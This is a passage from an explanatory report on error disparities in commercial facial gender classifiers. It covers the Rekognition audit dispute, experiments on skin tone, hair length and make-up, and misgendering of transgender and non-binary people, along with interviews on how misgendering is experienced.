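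Amazon also reports in the post that it compared parliamentary portraits with a million other faces and found "exactly zero false positive matches" at a threshold of 99%. That was a test of face recognition, so it has no bearing on gender labels.

### Do confidence thresholds change the result?

The auditors accepted every label, regardless of its confidence score. Amazon objected that nobody can judge its service without knowing the confidence threshold, and ITIF argued that ignoring confidence overstated the problem. As evidence, ITIF cited IBM's own repeat of the test, which found an error rate of 3.46%, compared with 16.97% in what ITIF called the initial study. The 16.97% figure actually came from the auditors' re-test and applied to darker women. The initial study had found 34.7%.

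The objection doesn't apply to Microsoft and Face++ in 2017, because neither returned a score that customers could use. It is partly valid for IBM, Kairos and Amazon. A customer who follows Amazon's advice and discards every label with a score below 99 will act on fewer wrong labels than the audit's error rates suggest.

Comparing IBM's two figures is still misleading. IBM used its own set of similar portraits and counted only labels with a score above 99%. Its 3.46% is therefore the error rate only among women whose labels passed that threshold, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how many were excluded. In the 2017 audit, IBM's scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people but ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women, so a 99% threshold would probably have removed many more labels from darker-skinned women than from any other group.

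In an invented example, 100 women and 100 men visit a shop, and its software labels all of the men correctly but mislabels 30 of the women as men. The shop reports that 35% of its visitors are women. It then introduces a strict threshold, which removes 25 wrong and 25 correct labels from the women and 5 correct labels from the men. Only 5 of the 50 women who still have labels are mislabeled, so the error rate for women falls from 30% to 10%. But the shop now counts 45 women among 145 labeled visitors, or 31%, which is further from the true share of 50%. A threshold helps when a missing label does no harm. An audit that uses one should also report the share of each group left without a label.

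Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed* summarises Buolamwini's other replies. She argued that a wrong label can have a high confidence score, which the service's results for boys with Down syndrome later illustrated. She also cited NIST research indicating that people who use facial analysis often keep the default settings. At about the same time, a sheriff's office in Oregon that used Rekognition to identify suspects told reporters, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." This concerned face recognition, not facial analysis, but it shows that customers don't always follow a manual's recommendations.

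Neither side published Amazon's error rates for each group at several confidence thresholds, along with the share of labels discarded at each. Those figures would have settled the dispute.

### Gender errors and recognition errors

Amazon and ITIF also objected that the audits had tested facial analysis, not face recognition. The 26 researchers replied that bias in one is a reason for concern about the other. Their argument depends on whether the same people and pictures cause errors in both.

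Qiu, Albiero and colleagues (2021), in *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?*, were the first to test this on individual photographs. They used 127,319 mugshot-style photographs of 26,401 Black and White Americans from the MORPH research collection. Microsoft's service, Amazon's service and the researchers' own classifier each labelled the gender of every face. Two face recognition programs then scored the similarity of pairs of photographs.

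Face recognition software can make two kinds of mistake. In a false match, it identifies two different people as the same person, which can lead the police to an innocent person. In a false non-match, it fails to recognise that two photographs show the same person, which can lock someone out of a phone or a building. False matches are more likely when different people get a high similarity score, and false non-matches are more likely when two photographs of the same person get a low one.

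When two photographs showed different people, their similarity depended on how many of the two gender labels were wrong. If only one was wrong, the faces were on average less similar than those in other pairs, perhaps because one looked more masculine and the other more feminine. If both were wrong, the faces were usually more similar. But pairs with two wrong labels are rare. Microsoft mislabelled 930 of the 24,857 photographs of Black women, so each of those 930 could be paired with about 23,900 correctly labelled photographs and at most 929 mislabelled ones. On balance, a photograph with a wrong gender label was slightly less likely than others to cause a false match.

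Photographs of the same person gave the opposite result. People with at least one mislabelled picture had pictures that were, on average, less similar to each other, which made a false non-match more likely. This held for all four groups and every combination of programs, though the difference was small for women. Qiu and colleagues noticed unusual hair length and poor exposure in some of the mislabelled photographs, either of which could also make a picture look less like the person's others.

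The study measured shifts in average similarity, not how many mistakes the programs would make at a particular threshold, and it used only one collection of photographs. Within those limits, it supports Amazon and ITIF on false matches, the error that matters most in police work, because it found that a wrong gender label is no sign that the same photograph will produce one. The researchers were right in their open letter that errors in gender labeling and face matching are connected, but wrong gender labels are linked mainly to false non-matches.

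Gender recognition and face recognition have high error rates for some of the same groups. According to Qiu and colleagues, a large 2019 NIST test of face recognition found lower accuracy for women than for men and for African Americans than for White people. A company that sells both therefore has good reason to test both for the same groups.

When a customer uses gender labels to narrow a search, a wrong label can cause a missed match by excluding the correct record. ITIF said the police don't use software to determine people's gender, while Buolamwini pointed to this kind of filtering as a possible use.

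### Figures from 2021

The same study provides later error rates for two of the disputed products. On the MORPH photographs, they were:

| Group | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 3.7% | 7.1% |
| Black men | 0.8% | 1.9% |
| White women | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| White men | 0.2% | 0.5% |

Both services were far more accurate than the worst ones in 2017 and 2018, but the groups ranked in much the same order. Amazon's service mislabelled Black women more than three times as often as White women and 14 times as often as White men. Every group had more than 10,000 photographs, so chance can't explain these differences. Amazon had found no significant difference in its own test, but that result did not hold for these photographs.

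Qiu and colleagues also ran the services on the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark. Amazon's error rate for darker women had fallen from 31.4% to 3.3%. Microsoft's error rate for the same group was 4.1%, up from 1.5% in the 2018 re-test, and it mislabelled 6.6% of the darker men. Unless the two studies treated faces that received no label differently, Microsoft's results suggest that an update can make a service less accurate for some groups.

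The researchers warn that the benchmark may no longer be a fair test, because its portraits had been available for years and vendors may in effect have trained on them. The researchers' own classifier, which had not been trained on them, mislabelled 19.6% of the darker women, close to Microsoft's rate in 2017. Amazon's error rate was also twice as high for Black women in the mugshots as for darker women in the parliamentary portraits. This could be because Amazon tuned its software to the benchmark, or because mugshots are harder to classify.

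The three programs also often mislabelled different photographs. Microsoft's program mislabelled 930 photographs of Black women, and only 540 of those were mislabelled by both of the other programs. For Black men, the figure was 169 of 440. An audit of one service therefore can't show which people another service will mislabel, even when the two have similar error rates.

The 2021 figures also can't be used as error rates for products on sale in 2026, because vendors keep updating their models. Both the size of the gaps and the ranking of the companies changed in the 15 months between the first two audits. Measuring the error rate of a current version requires testing that version on photographs its vendor hasn't used for training.

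## Why darker-skinned women are misclassified more often

Audits of gender classifiers compared error rates by skin type, but those rates do not show whether dark skin itself causes the errors. Cameras may expose dark skin badly. The darker-skinned women in the tests may also have had shorter hair, less make-up or facial features that were rare in the training photographs.

### Why group comparisons can't separate the causes

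The darker-skinned women in the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark are mostly African and the lighter-skinned women mostly Nordic, so the two groups probably differ in hair, make-up and facial structure as well as skin tone. Any of these differences could produce the observed error rates. Balakrishnan and colleagues call studies that use such photographs observational, because the researchers have to accept whatever combinations of features occur in them.

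Comparing only similar people helps a little, but the groups soon become small. Sorting the benchmark's roughly 567 women by six features with two values each, such as short or long hair, gives 64 combinations with an average of about nine women in each. Because the women aren't spread evenly, some combinations have fewer. This method also can't account for features that nobody recorded.

Isolating the effect of skin tone would require two photographs of the same woman that differ in nothing else. Few such pairs exist, so researchers have made them by editing real portraits or generating artificial ones.

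### Recolouring real portraits

Muthukumar and colleagues edited the portraits in their close copy of the benchmark, which included 212 darker-skinned and 296 lighter-skinned women, and ran them through the August 2018 version of IBM's gender classifier. They separated the brightness of each pixel from its colour. Skin in light and dark faces differed almost entirely in brightness, so the researchers changed only the brightness to change a person's skin type.

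They did this in two ways. The simpler one, a luminance shift, finds the most common brightness among the skin pixels, for example 90 on a scale from 0 to 255. To raise it to 150, the program adds 60 to the brightness values and caps the results at 255. This takes milliseconds, but the faces can look artificial.

The other method, optimal transport, uses the full distribution of skin brightness in a target face, including its highlights and shadows. The program finds the image closest to the original whose skin has that distribution. The results look more natural, but each image took 30 seconds to a minute to produce, so the researchers used only ten target faces.

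For each woman, they compared the original score for "male" with the average score of her recoloured versions:

| Change | Average change in the "male" score (95% confidence interval) | Labels that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Darker women lightened, luminance shift | −0.013 to 0.015 | 5 of 212 corrected |
| Darker women lightened, optimal transport | −0.071 to −0.003 | 9 of 212 corrected |
| Lighter women darkened, luminance shift | −0.010 to 0.001 | 0 of 296 became wrong |
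| Lighter women darkened, optimal transport | −0.035 to 0.016 | 2 of 296 became wrong |

The confidence interval in the second row excludes zero, so lightening moved the scores of darker women slightly towards "female" on average. Muthukumar and colleagues therefore understate their results when they conclude that skin type by itself has "a minimal effect".

IBM's classifier was 82.5% accurate for the 212 darker-skinned women, so it mislabelled about 37 of them (the paper elsewhere counts 33). Lightening with optimal transport corrected nine of those errors, or about a quarter, and the luminance shift corrected about a seventh. If no label changed from right to wrong, optimal transport reduced the error rate from 17.5% to about 13%, still far above the 1.5% for lighter-skinned women.

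The researchers also point out that lightening changed the scores of most darker-skinned women by no more than 0.1 (87% of them with the luminance shift and 77% with optimal transport). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all the scores were extreme. If IBM's classifier used a sigmoid, a face with z = 9 had a score of 0.9999. Lowering z to 5, almost halfway to the boundary between the labels, would only reduce the score to 0.993.

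*Color-Theoretic Experiments to Understand Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (Muthukumar, 2019) repeated the test on DEX, an open-source classifier from ETH Zurich. DEX mislabelled 39 of the 177 darker women whose faces the detector found. Lightening corrected 8 of these errors with the luminance shift and 10 with optimal transport. This time, both confidence intervals excluded zero. Darkening the 271 lighter women with optimal transport produced 6 new errors, in a group where DEX had originally made only 9.

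Skin tone therefore had a direct effect on both classifiers, although most of the errors remained after lightening. The size of the effect is uncertain because, as Muthukumar acknowledges, some edited faces look unrealistic and the method ignores how light falls on a face. An unrealistic edit could raise or lower a score. Muthukumar suggests that the ideal experiment would be to photograph the same people before and after tanning.

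### Exposure and shadow

Recolouring photos can't test whether cameras expose dark skin badly, because lightening a picture doesn't restore detail the camera failed to record. The face can therefore remain hard to classify.

The best evidence on exposure concerns face detection, the step before gender classification. *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021) tested commercial detectors on degraded images and reported an error measure of 9.7% for darker-skinned people and 8.5% for lighter-skinned people. Dim lighting raised this measure for both groups. In Muthukumar's test of DEX, standard detectors missed 35 of the 212 darker women (16.5%) and 25 of the 296 lighter women (8.4%), even though the images were well-lit official portraits.

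None of these studies measured how much exposure contributes to gender misclassification. It can't be the main obstacle for the benchmark's portraits, since Microsoft's 2018 update labelled nearly all the darker-skinned women correctly from the same pictures. It could matter more for a camera in a dim shop.

The software may also mistake shadow on dark skin for facial hair. In *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem*, Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues (2022) combined the results of Microsoft's and Amazon's facial analysis services to sort mugshots by facial hair. They checked the method on 300 African-American and 300 white men, including 100 in each group whom they judged clean-shaven. The combined software correctly classified 81 of the clean-shaven white men, but only 32 of the clean-shaven African-American men. It made almost no mistakes on men with facial hair.

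These aren't the error rates of either company's product, because the researchers wanted a clean-shaven group and excluded a man if even one service confidently reported facial hair. But the same rule applied to both groups, and the gap between them is very large. Bhatta and colleagues suggest that small shadows or variations in skin pigmentation caused the false reports.

This matters for women because facial hair is a strong cue for "male". The same software reported facial hair on 132 of 24,853 photographs of African-American women, but on only 2 of 10,940 photographs of white women. Such reports are too rare to explain most gender errors. Qiu and colleagues found that Microsoft's service mislabelled 930 photographs of Black women in the same collection, so the 132 could account for at most 14% of those errors. Fainter shadows could still raise the score for "male" even when the software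 doesn't report facial hair, but nobody has tested this.

### Hair length

Muthukumar and colleagues noticed that most of the darker women whom IBM's classifier mislabelled had short hair. They sorted all the women in their dataset by hair length and found these accuracies:

| | Darker women | Lighter women |
|---|---|---|
| Short hair | 75% | 90% |
| Long hair | 92% | 99.5% |
| Share with short hair | 72% | 46% |

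Of the 33 misclassified darker women, 29 had short hair. That is 88%, compared with 72% of all the darker women, so short hair was only somewhat more common among the errors. The counts and percentages also don't quite agree, since 29 errors among about 153 short-haired women would make the accuracy 81%, not 75%.

The table allows a rough estimate of how much of the gap comes from the larger share of darker women with short hair. If 46% of them had short hair, as among the lighter women, their accuracy would be

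0.46 × 75 + 0.54 × 92 ≈ 84%

instead of about 80%. The figures for lighter women combine to about 95%, so the gap would shrink from 15 points to 11. Hair length would then explain less than a third of the gap. The rest is a difference between women with hair of similar length. Short-haired darker women had two and a half times the error rate of short-haired lighter women.

"Short" hair is also a loose category. Balakrishnan and colleagues found almost no lighter-skinned women with short hair in their copy of the benchmark, while Muthukumar and colleagues counted 46% of lighter-skinned women as short-haired. The two teams must have defined "short" differently. A finer measure of hair length might explain more of the gap, because the short-haired darker-skinned women may have had shorter hair than the short-haired lighter-skinned women.

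Muthukumar and colleagues couldn't edit hair convincingly, so they removed it by cropping each picture to the face. IBM's product didn't let them control the crop. They therefore trained their own classifiers on 20,000 CelebA images, using support vector machines, a simpler method that finds a boundary between two groups of embeddings. One used embeddings from IBM's service, and the other used embeddings from a network called ResNet-50, with two different settings. The accuracies without hair were:

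| Group | IBM embeddings | ResNet-50, first setting | ResNet-50, second setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker women | 66.3% | 82.5% | 75.4% |
| Darker men | 91.5% | 95.5% | 97.6% |
| Lighter women | 80.6% | 97.6% | 95.5% |
| Lighter men | 96.9% | 97.2% | 100% |

The gap between darker and lighter women was still between 14 and 20 points, so a classifier can be much less accurate for darker women even when it can't use hair. Muthukumar and colleagues go further and conclude that hair length doesn't drive the gap. Their test doesn't support this for IBM's product, because the classifiers without hair were different ones with different training. A classifier that can use hair may rely on it heavily, so its gap can have a different cause even if the size is similar.

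### Make-up and facial structure

To find out what a classifier uses in the face itself, Muthukumar and colleagues searched each portrait for a small set of image details that was enough to produce the same label. They used their own CelebA-trained network for this. The search looks for an image Δ, built from parts of the original, that minimises

c × (penalty if Δ doesn't get the original label) + β‖Δ‖₁ + ‖Δ‖₂²

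The last two terms grow with the amount of detail in Δ, so the program removes as much detail as possible without changing the label. The constants c and β set the balance between keeping the label and removing detail.

For faces correctly labelled "female", the remaining details were mainly the lips, eyes and cheeks, and the lips looked pink or red. For faces correctly labelled "male", they were the nose and forehead. The researchers attribute the emphasis on lips to the make-up in celebrity photographs. Some darker-skinned women with short hair were labelled correctly, which the researchers think was probably because of the women's lips and cheeks.

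This supports a plausible explanation for the errors. A network that learned what a "female" mouth looks like mainly from white celebrities may find fewer of the cues it learned in an African parliamentarian's portrait. Make-up conventions differ between social groups and ages, as *My Kind of Woman* (2024) notes, and so do hairstyles. Women of European and African descent also differ on average in facial structure, including the cheekbones and lips, according to measurements that Muthukumar and colleagues cite.

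The experiment doesn't test this explanation, though. It identified details that were enough for a correct label, but the lack of those details may not be what causes an incorrect one. Nobody edited the lips or cheekbones in the misclassified women's photos to see whether the label changed. The network was also a less accurate substitute for IBM's.

### Faces generated to order

Balakrishnan and colleagues wanted to vary hair length as well as skin colour, so they used artificial faces made with StyleGAN2, an image generator that turns a list of numbers into a realistic portrait. A small change in the numbers makes a small change in the face. They generated 5,000 random faces and paid online workers to rate each one for gender, skin colour, hair length, age, facial hair, make-up and smiling. From these ratings they calculated how to adjust the numbers to change each feature.

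The directions overlapped at first. Shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine, because short hair and masculine features tend to occur together in the photographs the generator learned from. The researchers corrected each direction mathematically so that moving along it would not change the other rated features.

They then generated 1,000 sets of eight faces, one for each combination of lighter or darker skin, short or medium-length hair, and male or female appearance. Workers rated these faces too, and the researchers used those ratings as the correct answers because the generator sometimes produced a man when it should have produced a woman. After removing unrealistic or ambiguous faces and those of children and teenagers, they had 5,335 images.

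The researchers trained and tested two ResNet-50 classifiers, one on CelebA and the other on FairFace, a dataset built to balance race, gender and age. On real portraits from the parliamentary benchmark, both were much worse on darker-skinned women than on anyone else, as the commercial products had been. On the generated faces, they made more errors on women than on men, and more on women with short hair than on those with longer hair. Changing the skin colour had no consistent effect.

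The researchers then used logistic regression to estimate the effect of each feature while holding the other rated features constant. Facial hair had the largest effect on errors, followed by gender, hair length and make-up. Age also mattered, but skin colour had a negligible effect. The method measures effects in log odds, so an effect of 1 multiplies the odds of an error by about 2.7, which would raise an error rate of 5% to about 12.5%.

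Part of the effect of gender came from the classification threshold. At the usual value of 0.5, most errors were on women, but a threshold of 0.8 gave the fewest errors overall. This suggests that both classifiers were biased towards labelling these faces male.

Balakrishnan and colleagues conclude that errors that seemed to be caused by skin colour were caused by short hair, which was more common among the benchmark's darker-skinned women. Their experiment is better evidence on hair than the cropping test, because it changed the hair and kept the same classifier. It has several weaknesses as evidence on skin colour.

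The generator often added earrings when it made a darker-skinned face look female. Earrings are a cue for "female", so they may have prevented errors that darker skin would otherwise have caused. Because the workers didn't rate earrings, the regression couldn't correct for them.

They didn't rate facial structure either. If it stayed the same as the skin got darker, the experiment didn't test whether the features of women of African descent cause errors. If it changed too, neither skin color nor facial structure seems to have mattered much, at least for faces this generator can produce. The generator was trained on Flickr photographs and tended to produce white-looking faces, so it may have produced few of the faces on which classifiers fail most. The experiment also can't test the effect of camera exposure, because the faces were generated without a camera.

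All four researchers listed an affiliation with Amazon Web Services, whose product had done badly in an audit the year before. Amazon had an interest in the finding that skin colour wasn't the cause, but the paper describes its methods in detail and discloses the problem with earrings. The researchers say they left out commercial products because vendors can change them at any time. Their results therefore apply directly only to two research classifiers.

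Other researchers have since adapted the approach. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) used 10,200 generated faces to test face-matching programs. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) edits real photographs to change the face's apparent race or gender while keeping the clothing, pose and background the same. It uses the edited photographs to test vision-language models' judgements about income, education and safety. The same kind of edit could test the effect of skin tone and facial structure together on gender classifiers, which neither recolouring nor the generated faces did reliably.

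### Average faces of the misclassified

Owens, Freiburger and colleagues (2024), in *Face the Facts*, borrowed a method from social psychology to make classifier errors visible. They collected 1,492 photographs from seven research databases in which people had stated their own race and gender. Between December 2022 and May 2023, they ran them through Amazon Rekognition, Kairos, Face++ and Deepface, an open-source program. Black women had the highest error rate in all four:

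| Program | Accuracy for everyone | Results for Black people |
|---|---|---|
| Rekognition | 98.4% | Highest error rate among Black women |
| Kairos | 96.3% | 16 of 180 women and 6 of 151 men mislabelled |
| Face++ | 93.2% | Highest error rate among Black women, no men mislabelled |
| Deepface | 72.5% | About 80% of women mislabelled |

Among women, accuracy differed by race in every program. Among men, the researchers found no such difference.

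They then used software to average the faces in each group. It marked 106 points on each face, such as the corners of the eyes, aligned the faces by those points, and averaged the pixels. For Kairos, the average face of the Black women labelled "male" looked darker than that of the Black women labelled "female". The average face of the Black men mislabelled as women looked lighter than that of the other Black men. The average faces also seemed to differ in shape and facial hair.

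In Owens and colleagues' averages, darker skin and misclassification go together among Black women. The researchers consider it evident that darker skin underlies the errors, but the averages would look the same if the darker-skinned women also had shorter hair or different features. The researchers also judged the difference by eye, and one of the averages for Kairos combined just six men. The finding fits the small direct effect of skin tone in the recolouring experiments, but doesn't establish its size.

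The researchers also tested whether the images helped other people recognise bias. They presented Kairos's results once as numbers and once as average faces, and told participants that these came from two companies. A mostly white sample of 228 people gave the two versions similar bias ratings. A sample of 223 Black participants rated the version with faces as more biased, at 3.61 compared with 4.09 on a scale from 1 (very biased) to 7 (very unbiased).

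### Training data

Explaining an error involves both a feature in the picture, such as hair or make-up, and the training data that led the classifier to rely on that feature. Short hair, for example, leads to the label "male" because the classifier learned from photographs in which few women had short hair.

Balancing a training dataset by race doesn't ensure equal accuracy, just as Pew's experiment found that balancing men and women didn't. The classifier trained on FairFace still did much worse on darker-skinned women in real portraits, although the dataset was meant to be balanced by race. A balanced dataset can still contain few Black women with short hair and no make-up.

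Research on face recognition gives similar results. Albiero, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy*, report that training on equal numbers of men and women didn't make the software equally accurate for both. When they instead tested the software, without retraining it, on photographs of men and women with similar amounts of visible face, women's rate of false non-matches in mugshots fell to the men's level or slightly below. That result concerns identification, but it shows how much hairstyles can affect a comparison between groups.

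Krishnan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it was still unknown whether unequal training data or the design of the algorithms caused the gender errors. Vendors could have helped answer this by disclosing what they changed when their error rates fell. Researchers could test it directly by training the same network several times, adding different photographs each time, such as short-haired women of all races or darker-skinned women with long hair, and comparing the errors.

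### How the causes combine

Hair length has the best experimental support, because changing it altered the error rates of two classifiers while most other features stayed the same. Skin tone has a smaller direct effect, which appeared in the recolouring tests but not with generated faces. Make-up affected errors in the regression. Facial structure is a reasonable explanation for the remaining errors, but no experiment has isolated its effect. The evidence on exposure comes mostly from face detection.

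Features can combine to cause an error even if none of them would cause it alone. For example, an invented classifier, where positive z again means "male", might give z = −8 for a lighter-skinned woman with long hair and make-up. Short hair adds 5, the absence of make-up adds 5, and darker skin adds 1. With short hair alone, her score is −3 and the classifier labels her "female". With short hair and no make-up, her score is +2 and it labels her "male".

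A darker-skinned woman with short hair and no make-up scores +3. Lightening her picture lowers the score to +2, so the label stays "male" and a recolouring experiment would show no effect of skin tone. Either long hair or make-up would lower the score to −2 and correct the label. For another woman, whose other features add up to −0.5, darker skin raises the score to +0.5 and changes the label to "male". Lightening would therefore correct a minority of the errors, as it did for IBM's classifier and DEX, even though darker skin had raised the score of every darker-skinned woman.

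### "Not skin tone" doesn't mean "not a racial disparity"

The experiments test whether a woman's label would change if only her skin were lighter, while an audit identifies which women get wrong labels. A classifier can ignore skin tone completely and still mislabel Black women far more often than white women.

Discrimination law in the United States makes a similar distinction. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a characteristic such as race. Disparate impact means putting one racial group at a disadvantage through a rule that doesn't mention race. A classifier that treats short hair as a sign that someone is a man applies the same rule to everyone, but in the portraits Muthukumar and colleagues used, that rule counted against 72% of the darker women and 46% of the lighter women.

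Owens and colleagues point out that race also involves more than skin tone. The shape of lips and cheekbones differs on average between people of African and European descent. If the remaining errors come from these features in women's faces, the problem would be more closely tied to race, and a developer couldn't solve it by adjusting the brightness of the pictures.

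## Errors on transgender and non-binary people, and their consequences

The audits by skin type compared the software's labels with the gender that records or researchers gave for each person. Testing the software on transgender people requires photographs of people who have stated their own gender, and researchers had few of these. For their 2019 study of commercial services, Scheuerman and colleagues used portraits that people had posted of themselves on Instagram with gender hashtags.

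### The hashtag test

The researchers asked seven queer, transgender or non-binary acquaintances which words people use for their own gender. They chose #man, #woman, #transman, #transwoman, #nonbinary, #genderqueer and #agender from the 24 suggestions. They downloaded recent Instagram posts with these hashtags rather than top posts, because Instagram's selection of top posts favours celebrities. They kept a picture only if it was clear, had no distorting filter and showed a single face that was at least three-quarters visible. This left 2,450 portraits, 350 for each hashtag.

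Four services with a gender field then labelled the portraits. The researchers counted "male" as correct for #man and #transman, and "female" as correct for #woman and #transwoman. The recall figures were:

| Service | #man | #transman | #woman | #transwoman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 95.4% | 61.7% | 99.4% | 90.6% |
| Clarifai | 98.3% | 76.0% | 95.1% | 77.4% |
| IBM | 97.4% | 71.4% | 98.6% | 94.3% |
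| Microsoft | 99.4% | 72.8% | 100% | 87.1% |
| Average | 97.6% | 70.5% | 98.3% | 87.3% |

(The paper's text names Microsoft as the most accurate service for trans men, but its table shows that Clarifai was. The table also lists only 100 pictures for Microsoft's result on #woman, which may be a misprint for 350.)

On average, the services mislabelled 29.5% of the #transman portraits, about twelve times their error rate for #man. They mislabelled 12.7% of the #transwoman portraits, more than seven times their error rate for #woman. With 350 pictures in a group, chance can shift an error rate by up to about five percentage points. That is too little to explain these gaps, but it could explain Clarifai's three-point lead over Microsoft on trans men.

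Amazon was the least accurate service on trans men but the second most accurate on trans women, probably because it labelled too many faces "female". A service that does this classifies more trans women correctly and more trans men incorrectly. Of the 1,400 portraits in the table, 700 should have been labelled "female". Amazon gave that label to 815 and Clarifai to 694. Across trans men and trans women together, Amazon labelled 76% correctly, Clarifai 77%, Microsoft 80% and IBM 83%. Changing Amazon's threshold for labelling a face "female" would therefore mostly have exchanged errors on trans men for errors on trans women.

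Amazon's service leaned towards "female", but when auditors had earlier tested it on parliamentary portraits, most of its errors were women labelled "male". The direction of a service's errors evidently depends on the pictures as well as the model.

Scheuerman and colleagues suspect that the vendors' training photographs included few transgender people, and that the men in them looked more alike than the women did. This is plausible, but nobody outside the companies could check it. Age may also be a factor, since gender classifiers often mislabel boys. If the people who used #transman were younger than those who used #man, age would explain some of the gap between the two groups, but the researchers didn't record ages.

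Classifiers can misgender people even when a photo contains visible signs of their gender. Microsoft's classifier labelled a bearded trans man female, although he was holding up a syringe and his caption said he was back on testosterone. Amazon's labelled a shirtless trans man female, although he had scars from chest surgery. A person who knew what the scars meant would have understood that he was a trans man, but a classifier that works on a cropped face doesn't process the chest.

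### What the hashtags leave uncertain

The 350 people under each hashtag aren't a representative sample of any population. Someone who tags a portrait #transman has chosen to be publicly transgender. Scheuerman and colleagues point out that a trans man whom strangers always recognise as a man may use #man instead, so neither #man nor #woman consists only of cisgender people. If trans men who are easily recognised as men tend to use #man, the 70.5% figure underestimates accuracy for trans men in general.

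Other features of the test could make the figures too high. People tend to post portraits that show them as they want to look, but they can't choose the images that a camera above a shop door takes of them. The researchers also removed blurred and partly hidden faces. Some people who use #transwoman are also non-binary, so "female" may be the wrong label for them even though the test counted it as correct.

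The figures also describe products from 2019 or earlier, not the current versions.

Even a large gap between the error rates for transgender and cisgender people hardly affects a vendor's overall accuracy. Suppose that 100,000 people pass a camera, that 1% of them are trans men and trans women in equal numbers, and that everyone else is cisgender. With the average error rates in the table, treating #man and #woman as cisgender, the software mislabels about 2,030 cisgender people and 211 transgender people, so about nine in ten of the people it mislabels are cisgender. A transgender person is about ten times as likely to be mislabeled as a cisgender person, but overall accuracy is still 97.8%, compared with 97.9% if nobody were transgender.

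### Errors that training can and can't remove

When a service labels a trans man female, the correct label was one of its options, so better training might have prevented the error. The table gives a minimum for how many such errors were avoidable with the technology of the time. Clarifai labelled 266 of the #transman portraits correctly and Amazon 216, so Clarifai correctly labelled at least 50 of the 134 portraits that Amazon got wrong, more than a third. Likewise, IBM correctly labelled at least 59 of the 79 trans women whom Clarifai mislabelled.

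Training can't remove all errors on transgender people. A trans man who has not taken hormones may look very much like a woman of the same age with the same haircut. If their faces produce nearly the same embedding, the software will give them the same label, which will be wrong for one of them.

A two-option gender field has no correct answer for a non-binary person, so Scheuerman and colleagues recorded recall for #nonbinary, #genderqueer and #agender as 0% without needing to count results. One person in the #genderqueer group had written in capitals that nobody should call them a girl or "she", but every service with a gender field labelled them female.

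This sets a limit on accuracy. If non-binary people make up a share s of the people whom the software labels, and it labels a share r of everyone else correctly, then

accuracy = r × (1 − s)

A service's accuracy can't exceed the share of people for whom one of its labels is correct. In the hashtag collection, three of the seven groups have no correct label, so the limit is 4/7, or 57%. The services averaged 88% on the other four groups, which gives them about 51% on the whole collection. In a crowd where 1% of people are non-binary, the limit is 99%. More photographs, a larger network or a better threshold can improve accuracy on people who have a correct label, but they can't raise the limit.

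A strict confidence threshold doesn't solve this either. It would leave non-binary people unlabeled, which may be better than a wrong label, only if their scores fell near the middle of the scale. Many non-binary people look like women or men to strangers, and the software is likely to score their faces near one end of the scale and mislabel them.

The limit applies only if the label is supposed to match gender identity and not perceived gender.

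### Interviews about being misgendered by a machine

Error rates don't measure how much a wrong label matters to the person who gets it. Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham interviewed 13 transgender people by telephone for *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?* (2018). Most described themselves in terms other than simply "man" or "woman", such as non-binary, genderqueer or bigender. The researchers sought out three participants who worked in technology, in case technical knowledge made people more favourable to automated gender recognition.

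The researchers described possible uses in marketing, security and robots, choosing examples that weren't obviously good or bad. They also asked the participants to imagine the software getting their gender right or wrong. Seven thought that a machine misgendering them would be worse than a person doing so, three thought it would be the same and three thought it would be better. (The division isn't perfectly clean, because the paper also lists one of the last three among the people who found a computer's supposed objectivity more hurtful.)

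Those who thought being misgendered by a machine would be worse than by a person gave several reasons. Some expected it to add to the misgendering they already experienced daily, which one called "death by a thousand paper cuts". Two said they can correct a person but might never learn what a machine had recorded. Others said that computers seem objective, so the label would feel like a measurement of their body rather than a stranger's opinion.

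The participants who saw no difference held the designers responsible and considered them as fallible as anyone else. Two of those who preferred the machine's mistake said they would blame it on bad design, and one imagined thinking, "Oh, this machine is stupid."

None of the 13, including the three technologists, could think of a benefit to the people the software labels. The paper doesn't address benefits to the paying customer, such as an advertiser. A 2019 study by Scheuerman and colleagues, however, suggests a possible benefit to some transgender people. A trans woman had posted a portrait on a day when she was distressed about her body, and the services gave it labels such as "lady" and "girl". These labels might have pleased her, but she had not seen them.

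The interviews are good evidence of what people fear and why, but a poor basis for percentages. The researchers recruited through Facebook groups, personal contacts and community centres in their own city. They acknowledge that no participant had experienced the software misgendering them, so participants were predicting how they would feel.

Hamidi and colleagues also cite a US survey in which 41% of transgender respondents had attempted suicide. Among those whose coworkers regularly misgendered them, the figure was 56%. Misgendering may well contribute to the difference, but workplaces where it is routine are probably hostile in other ways. The survey also covered misgendering by coworkers rather than by software.

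For *Decoding faces*, Beretta, Voto and Rozera (2024) built an online survey that sent participants to a second web page, where a gender recognition system was designed to misgender them. They then asked participants how uncomfortable this had been. Many participants strongly agreed that being misgendered by a machine is worse than being misgendered by a human, but almost as many answers rated it as less bad or no different. This resembles the seven-to-six split in the interviews.

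The survey supports only limited conclusions. Participants who agreed that being misgendered by a machine is worse than being misgendered by a person also tended to agree that it is better. These statements contradict each other, so some participants may have misread them or agreed with everything, though the researchers take the pattern as a sign of consistent views. The paper also reports in one place that people who make less effort to express their gender through their face felt more discomfort, but in another that those who make more effort are more prone to distress. The researchers call their findings preliminary. They measured reactions to a staged error, so the study does not show how often real classifiers make such errors.

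In advertising, the most common commercial use, people seldom find out how the software has classified them. *Gender is personal* (Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham, 2018) describes an exception in a Norwegian pizzeria, where an advertising screen crashed and displayed its code. Customers learned that it had been showing ads for salad to women and ads for meat to men. The immediate effect of a wrong label there is a less suitable advertisement. The interview participants who mentioned such screens objected instead that nobody had asked for their consent.

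### Giggle's face check

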